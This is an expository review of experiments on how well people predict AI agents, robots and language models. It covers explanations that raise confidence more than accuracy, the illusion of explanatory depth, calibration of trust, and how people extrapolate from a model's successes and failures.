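People did much better in an experiment by Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training*. Their robot picked up blocks from six places on a table and sorted them into two bins. It took tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones, and put tall blocks in one bin and small blocks in the other. The robot's action $a$ depends on its sensor readings $o$ in two steps:

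$$\hat{s}=g(o),\qquad a=\pi(\hat{s})$$

The vision software $g$ turns the readings into an estimated state $\hat{s}$, and the policy $\pi$ chooses an action for that state. The state lists which of the four kinds of block, if any, is at each of the six places and in the gripper, so there are $5^7$ (about 80,000) possible states.

The 24 participants, recruited at Rice University, learned about the robot using software that selected examples and let them set up their own scenes. Half could use only a virtual robot, while the others could also use the physical one. Everyone then answered 15 questions about familiar scenes. In ten, they predicted the robot's action, and in the other five, they designed a scene in which it would take a given action. In another 15 questions, they predicted what the physical robot would do in unfamiliar scenes, which had several objects in one place, objects in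 unexpected places, unexpected kinds of object, or different room lighting.

| Training | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual robot only | 97% | 75% |
| Virtual and physical robot | 100% | 81% |

The scores on familiar scenes are remarkable, given that participants had seen fewer than 0.1% of the possible states. On unfamiliar scenes, participants with access to the physical robot answered about one more question in 15 correctly than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Even if the difference is real, it may be due to longer training rather than the robot itself, because participants with access trained for over 13 minutes in total, compared with about three and a half minutes for the others.

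Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people did fairly well on unfamiliar scenes because they correctly guessed that the robot would ignore objects it had never seen. The two-step formula makes this a sensible guess. The robot's list of states has no entry for a shoe, so the software must either treat a shoe as one of the four kinds of block or ignore it. If it ignores the shoe, the robot keeps sorting the remaining blocks in the usual order, which participants could already predict.

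This guess would fail for an object that the software mistakes for a block. One participant tested the physical robot with a green packet of chewing gum and green marker pens to see whether it would pick them up. Changes in lighting could also cause mistakes with ordinary blocks. Qian and Unhelkar report only the average score across all unfamiliar scenes, so we can't tell whether people did worse on these harder cases.

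A robot's behaviour is harder to predict when it can attempt many household tasks, because the whole task may be new. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and showed them requests such as moving a can of soup to the refrigerator. They gave participants different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, some from similar tasks. Each type of information made people more likely to say they had enough to assess the robot, and success rates had the larger effect. This result measures how well informed people felt, not whether they correctly predicted the robot's performance.

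### Why the results differ so much

The 4% for the grid agent is hard to compare with the 75% or 81% for the sorting robot because the experiments differ in almost every way.

| Study | Participants and preparation | Question | Obvious guess | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | Online workers who watched ten videos | Which video shows what the agent does next? | It succeeds again | Usually not |
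| Greydanus and colleagues | Students who watched two agents play | Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Both follow the ball | Not for the overfitted agent |
| Qian and Unhelkar | People at a university who saw about 50 examples or more | What will the robot do? | It ignores strange objects | Probably often |

Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. Frost and colleagues point out that the online workers probably had little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study the agent. People in the robot experiment came to a laboratory, chose many of their own examples and could ask for more. But inexperience and inattention would normally move scores towards chance, not far below it.

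The answer options are a better explanation for the 4%, because one of the wrong videos showed the success that people probably expected. If the researchers had replaced it with a video of a second kind of failure, people with the same expectation would have had no obvious choice and might have scored close to 33% without understanding the agent any better.

The accuracy of people's predictions probably depends most on how well the obvious guess works. If the grid agent had succeeded from the new room, people who expected it to succeed everywhere would have scored close to 100% and would have seemed to understand it very well. Similarly, people's predictions about the sorting robot might have been much worse if its software had mistaken most of the strange objects for blocks.

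No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative. Researchers could test it by scoring predictions separately for cases where the obvious guess is right and cases where it is wrong. With the sorting robot, for example, they could compare predictions about a shoe that it ignores with predictions about a packet of gum that it picks up.

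## When explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

An observer who predicts a policy's behaviour wrongly may do no harm if she knows that she is guessing, because she can run a test before relying on her prediction. If she feels sure, she may not bother. An explanation ought to make her predictions more accurate, but it might only make her surer of them. The argument that this happens has four steps:

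1. An explanation makes people feel that they understand a decision.
2. They take this feeling as a sign that they can predict the system's other decisions.
3. The feeling is only weakly related to how accurately they predict.
4. So explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

The first three steps are claims about people, and experiments could refute any of them. Even if all three are true, a particular explanation may still improve predictions, so the argument shows only that increased confidence is poor evidence of increased accuracy.

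### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

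*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four reasons, proposed by Rozenblit and Keil, why people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They can name a device's parts and assume they know how the parts work together. They don't have a clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they rarely have to give one. The second reason applies easily to AI, since many explanations list the inputs that mattered.

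But the illusion concerns mechanisms, and people can often predict what a device will do without knowing its mechanism. Someone who can't explain how a toilet works still knows what will happen when she presses the handle. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be part of the cause of the illusion, because people asked how something works may answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. With AI explanations, people would make the opposite mistake of expecting to predict the rest of a policy's decisions because they know the reasons for a few. Rozenblit and Keil's result makes that mistake plausible, but they didn't test it.

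### Testing the illusion on loan predictions

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of an AI's predictions. Their participants played private lenders on a website where an AI estimated each borrower's risk of default. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input's features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

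Here $\phi_0$ is the average risk, which was 32%, and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. It could have a different effect for another borrower because the features interacted. A person who studies a few borrowers can therefore understand each explanation and still infer the wrong general rule.

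Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A moderator supervised 40 of them by video call, and 107 online workers took part alone.

| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
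| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations significantly raised the unsupervised group's ratings, which supports the first step of the argument. Both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. On average, supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and unsupervised participants answered 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 minutes for the others. Answering the prediction questions didn't lower the average rating in any group. The unsupervised group's average fell only after its members saw the results, so making bad predictions apparently feels much like making good ones.

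The study doesn't show that confidence rose more than accuracy, because nobody answered the prediction questions before seeing the explanations. The explanations helped if people would have got 1.9 questions right without them, but if people would have got 2.7 right anyway, the explanations only made them feel better informed. A fall in ratings after a poor result may also just be a sensible response to new information.

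### Does feeling informed lead people to expect to predict?

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system. Most mentioned being able to predict it, although they weren't asked about prediction. This suggests that many people connect understanding a system with being able to predict it.

The feeling of understanding is also associated with trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised average ratings of understanding by 0.351 points and of trust by 0.255. People reported 0.682 more points of trust for each extra point of understanding, so the gain in understanding could account for 0.239 points (0.351 × 0.682), nearly all of the gain in trust. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked the explanation might have raised both. Trusting a system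 is also different from expecting to predict what it will do.

Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, and gave it to 200 people who had to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how many predictions were correct. Making the program more random made people's predictions less accurate, but did not make the program feel less predictable.

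One result counts against the argument. People who found the program more predictable did predict it better, so the feeling carries some information, although people who trusted the program more predicted it worse. The argument can still hold, because a feeling can distinguish good predictors from bad ones without showing whether an explanation has improved anyone's predictions. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether people can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. An explanation could change their answers without changing what they expect the system to do next.

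### Guessing a Ms. Pacman agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared confidence with accuracy for four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a video game in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Energy pills let the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Each agent had a different reward:

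- +1 for each dot eaten
- +1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- +0.5 for each time step survived
- −0.5 for each time step survived, so that the agent tried to lose a life quickly

The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, so there were 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

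| Explanation | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence giving its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they were correct about half as often with the sentence. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. Explanations therefore don't always make people feel informed, since a technical one like the forecast may leave them feeling lost.

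Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the reward forecast, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three agents was close to chance. With the video, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People seem to have inferred the goal from the highlighted objects, but the network relied on different objects than people would have expected for its goal.

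Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The table shows the share of correct answers at each level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Video | Expected rewards | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
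| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, apart from five "very unconfident" answers. With the next-action sentence, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose. That decline depends on the 57 answers at the two extremes of confidence, and accuracy hardly changed between "unconfident" and "confident", so it is safer to conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy for the next-action sentence.

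The low accuracy is unsurprising because a single action gives little information about a goal. An agent that turns left may be heading for a dot or avoiding a ghost. People's confidence is more worrying. They were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers based on the sentence, and only about 28% of those were correct.

Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment can't show that the explanations caused this overconfidence. People might have been just as sure after seeing only the game. Some participants also said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks once the main questions began.

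### Longer reasons for a language model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied a different prediction, whether a language model's answer is correct. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

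One of their measures, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the difference is between the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. A lower score is better. The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Adding ten points to every confidence estimate changes calibration but not AUC.

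The models' internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' usual explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations evidently left out much of the information about likely errors that the models' internal probabilities contained.

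A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am not sure", and others added short or long reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no difference.

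This is some of the best evidence for the argument because the short phrase gave people the answer and a statement of confidence without any reasons. Adding reasons raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, so the figures are a poor guide to how well people would judge today's models. The effect of length may still hold for newer models, since it concerns how people read.

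### When the preferred explanation depends on the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings identify the explanations that help people make decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

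In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

| Measure | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
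| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the photographs, while those who judged the meals trusted and preferred the ingredients. But the people judging meals noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the photographs. The differences in trust were small, though repeating both experiments gave the same main results. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answers forces people to think about its explanations, whereas people judging a meal can skip the explanations and accept the advice. When 11 other participants judged meals while thinking aloud, most preferred the photographs, as the people predicting the AI's answers had.

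This experiment also shows a limit of prediction tests. Participants predicted the AI equally accurately with either explanation, but one explanation was much better at exposing the AI's mistakes. The 64% score was also poor, because participants in the prediction test knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right.

### A transparent model and a flat with three bathrooms

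*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, using a model that was itself easy to understand and that estimated the prices of flats in New York. The model used either two features of the flat or eight. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its output, but all saw the same flats and the same estimates.

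The two-feature formula started with a base amount and added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. In the two experiments that tested this, people who could see the formula predicted the model's output more accurately than anyone else. They could calculate the output on the spot, but some also seemed to have learned the rule. In a pilot, their own estimates for new flats were closer to the model's before they saw its output.

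In these two experiments, an explanation improved predictions but had little effect on confidence, which does not fit the argument. In the first, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points out of 5, than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. In the second, the difference was not significant. People who saw the formula did not follow the model's estimates more closely in either experiment.

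One unusual flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued the extra two bathrooms at \$700,000, which was far too much. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. Participants without the formula apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, but their own estimates of the price were better.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and the formula did no harm. In the fourth, it did harm again, except when a message warned people about unusual layouts. A person can know exactly what a model will output and still miss that the output is wrong. For a worker or doctor deciding whether to accept a recommendation, noticing a wrong output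 matters more than predicting it. The version that displayed all eight features and their weights helped people do neither, and those who saw it were the worst at predicting the model.

### Explanations that improve both

An obvious reply is that some explanations make people both more confident and more accurate, so their confidence is justified. The experiments include several examples. The Ms. Pacman videos had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy. When Buçinca and colleagues' participants judged meals with the AI's advice, explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and correct answers from 68% to 74%. (Accepting all the AI's advice would have given 75%.)

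Whether an explanation helps can depend on small differences in its content. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. A range covers many inputs at once, which may be why it helped.

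Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's wording to its internal confidence could improve people's judgements. They selected the responses in which a model said "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium and "sure" when it was high.

| Model | Calibration error, usual explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, usual explanations | AUC, matched wording |
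|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, which biases the results in the method's favour. For GPT-3.5, however, the results averaged over all the boundaries they tried were better than with the usual explanations. Judging the model more accurately didn't help participants answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because those who doubted an answer rarely knew a better one.

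The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who did not know how to solve a problem judged an AI's solution more accurately with any of the tested explanations than with the solution alone. Explanations that gave reasons for and against the answer did about as well as summaries of the model's reasoning, and led fewer people to accept wrong answers. People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation.

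So the reply is right that explanations can improve both. The successful ones seem to give people information about what they have to judge, such as what the agent does in similar situations or how likely the answer is to be wrong. A long justification of an answer may contain neither. But this doesn't make ratings more useful, because people may rate helpful and unhelpful explanations similarly, as they did with the Ms. Pacman video and the next-action sentence. Hase and Bansal couldn't identify the helpful explanations from ratings either.

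### What a study has to measure

In this invented example, three groups predict whether an agent will succeed in each of 100 new situations and give the probability that each prediction is right.

| Group | Correct | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 65% | 67% | 62% |
| Explanation A | 75% | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| Explanation B | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

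Explanations A and B both raise confidence by 15 points. With A, accuracy also rises by 15 points, and people are less sure of their wrong predictions than of their right ones. With B, accuracy stays the same, and people are as sure of their wrong predictions as of their right ones. Researchers would need to record both confidence and accuracy to see that B is worse than no explanation, because B looks as good as A on confidence alone and merely unhelpful on accuracy alone.

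To tell these cases apart, researchers need a group without explanations and a record of confidence and accuracy for every prediction. Probabilities are better than labels such as "confident" because researchers can compare them directly with the share of correct answers. If everyone makes predictions twice, some people should do so without explanations both times, to measure the effect of practice. Length alone can raise confidence, so it would also help to give one group an equally long text with no useful information.

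Researchers should also measure the decision that the prediction is meant to inform. They could not have properly judged the formula for flat prices or the two explanations of the meal AI from predictions of the model's output alone. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording how long people take, as a rough sign of mental effort, though they warn that this measure is very noisy.

Studies should also report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar situations. An explanation may make people justifiably confident about how an agent will behave in rooms where they have watched it, but they may then feel just as confident about a room it has never entered. An average over all the rooms could hide this overconfidence, particularly if most of the test questions are about familiar rooms.

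## How people extrapolate from the successes and failures they see

People ask language models and household robots to do far more things than anyone has tested. A user with a new request has usually seen only a few earlier answers or attempts, so she has to extrapolate from them. People did this when they saw a grid agent succeed in one room and assumed it would succeed everywhere. Several studies since 2024 have measured how people extrapolate and whether the systems' abilities match what people expect.

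### How one answer changes a belief

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule that people follow the human generalization function. Let $f$ be a model, $x'$ a question that a person has seen it answer, and $x$ a question that she hasn't. Her belief that the model will get $x$ right is $b(x \mid f)$ before she sees the answer to $x'$ and $b(x \mid x', f)$ afterwards. The change is

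$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

For example, suppose she thinks of the model as she would a new student. In her experience, half of students are strong and get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. The other half are weak and get 60% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right. Before seeing any answers, she gives a student a 35% chance of getting a hard question right. The table shows how one answer should change that estimate.

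| What she sees | Chance that the student is strong | Belief about another hard question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 35% | |
| Easy question, right | 61% | 41% | +6 points |
| Easy question, wrong | 11% | 16% | −19 points |
| Hard question, right | 86% | 53% | +18 points |
| Hard question, wrong | 31% | 25% | −10 points |

A wrong answer to an easy question does the most to lower her belief that the student is strong, because strong students get only 5% of easy questions wrong, compared with 40% for weak students. The chance that this student is strong falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

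These conclusions are sensible for students but can be wrong for a model. Suppose a model gets 66% of questions right, whether they are easy or hard, and its mistakes are random. A wrong answer to an easy question is then no worse a sign than a wrong answer to a hard one, so someone who judges the model like a student will give up on it too soon.

### Collecting 19,000 judgments

Vafa and colleagues measured this function with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised the estimate. Respondents did this for 15 pairs of questions, without learning the name of any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. One test covers school and professional subjects such as chemistry and law, and the other contains reasoning puzzles chosen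 to be hard for language models.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most people didn't change their estimates. For instance, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy is unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of its arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

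They then tested how well software could predict whether people would change their estimates for 492 new pairs. BERT's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. GPT-4, given ten examples, reached only 0.64. People's extrapolations therefore follow patterns that a fairly simple model can learn. However, the researchers had chosen the test pairs from those to which BERT had given the highest and lowest probabilities of a change, so its AUC would probably be lower for ordinary pairs.

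BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect people's beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would, as in the student example. One respondent wrote that they changed their mind because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

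### How a more capable model can do worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions, but users choose which questions to give a model, partly according to what they think it can do. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two measures of performance are

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

In the first measure, $p(x)$ is question $x$'s share of a fixed test. In the second, $h(x \mid f)$ is its share of the questions that people give to the model $f$. A model that answers every question at least as well as another model can still score lower on the second measure, but never on the first.

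Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, and this version adds numbers. A user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user judges the first model correctly and gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can also do the easier single-variable ones. She gives it all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong and the other 200 right.

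The second model is less accurate (67% compared with 100%) but gives twice as many right answers. If a right answer benefits the user by 1 and a wrong one harms her by $c$, her net benefit is 100 with the first model and $200 - 100c$ with the second. The more capable model is therefore worse for her only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps her.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers combined eight models' answers with BERT-based estimates of what people would believe. Each pair of questions earned a score of

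$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the estimated belief, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. The score rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. A larger $\alpha$ corresponds to a more cautious user, who gives the model a question only if her belief is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The table shows average scores, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1.

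| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | **0.392** |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | **0.569** | **0.408** | 0.379 |

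GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models and did best at the 50% and 90% thresholds, but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked which positions players held in a football match after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

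The reversal in the table is small. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is almost entirely the average of $1-b$ over the questions the model got wrong. People's estimated confidence on those questions was therefore about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions. Nobody in the study decided which questions to give a model, and someone who insisted on 99% confidence wouldn't use either model at a belief of 62%. The experiment supports the idea that better models can mislead people about their remaining mistakes, but it doesn't show that cautious users would get better results from Alpaca than from GPT-4.

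A smaller experiment used school chemistry questions and logic puzzles to compare how respondents extrapolate from a language model's answers and from another person's. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. The more confident they were that a person would answer correctly, the more often the person did. This relationship was less clear for language models. Since respondents couldn't tell the two apart, the difference must come from how people and models perform, not from respondents' beliefs about AI.

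### Applying human difficulty to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge an AI by what people find hard. They used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. GPT-3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but GPT-3.5 was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard.

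Participants estimated how likely either a random person or ChatGPT was to solve a problem. For each extra percentage point of people who had got the problem wrong, their estimates fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. How hard people found a problem didn't predict ChatGPT's performance, but participants apparently thought it did, though less well than it predicted a person's. When they then saw the result on another problem, they changed their estimates most after failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones, as in the student example.

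Even many rounds of feedback didn't always correct this. In another experiment, people assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give the AI only the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Giving everything to the AI would solve only slightly fewer problems than the best strategy, an average of 13.2 instead of 14.4 out of ten easy and ten hard problems.

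People can also reject a good system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a chatbot that gives parenting advice and answered most questions well. They showed some of its mistakes to current and expecting parents. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are equally useless, but only the first is a misunderstanding that a person might have. Of the participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

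*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a later laboratory study, cites both papers as evidence that people extrapolate from language models as if they were human. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied what happens when people use one AI for several kinds of task. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in varying order.

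For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. So if one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is right 35% of the time, their first estimates for trip planning will differ by 15 to 20 points, even though the AI is equally good at planning trips for both.

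New evidence then corrected these estimates slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared people with a Bayesian learner, whose belief changes after round $t$ by

$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is the previous belief, and $n_0$ is how many past observations the person's initial belief is worth. The researchers worked out $n_0$ by asking people how much one right or wrong answer would change their belief. If someone starts at 70% with $n_0 = 9$, a mistake in the first round should lower their belief by 7 points. People typically changed their beliefs by about half as much as the formula required.

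Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. This is fair in their experiment because they set the three accuracies themselves. In ordinary use, an assistant that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, so some carry-over makes sense.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied on a larger scale how models' mistakes relate to how hard people find the questions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They also asked people how hard the questions were and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 that represents an average person's expected failure rate.

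Models generally made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but they used only school mathematics, while Zhou and colleagues' addition problems had between one and 100 digits. How hard people find a question may be a better guide to model mistakes when the questions vary widely in difficulty.

Even over the wide range, people couldn't tell where to trust the models from how hard the questions were for humans. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any subject, after allowing for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

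Zhou and colleagues measure this with difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. The two invented models below have the same average accuracy, and both do worse on harder questions.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High concordance | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Low concordance | 85% | 65% | 50% |

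A user who learns the first model's limit can safely rely on it for easy and medium questions. She has to check every answer from the second model, even though difficulty still helps her predict its accuracy.

Models trained to follow instructions and respond to human feedback made this harder. Earlier models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't solve, while the later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. Relying on the models was close to safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are simple to check.

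The models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used the long step-by-step reasoning that later models use. In follow-up examples from 2024, Zhou and colleagues showed that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned the letters of "yummy" into "mummy". Such mistakes still occurred, but we can't tell how often from examples the researchers selected.

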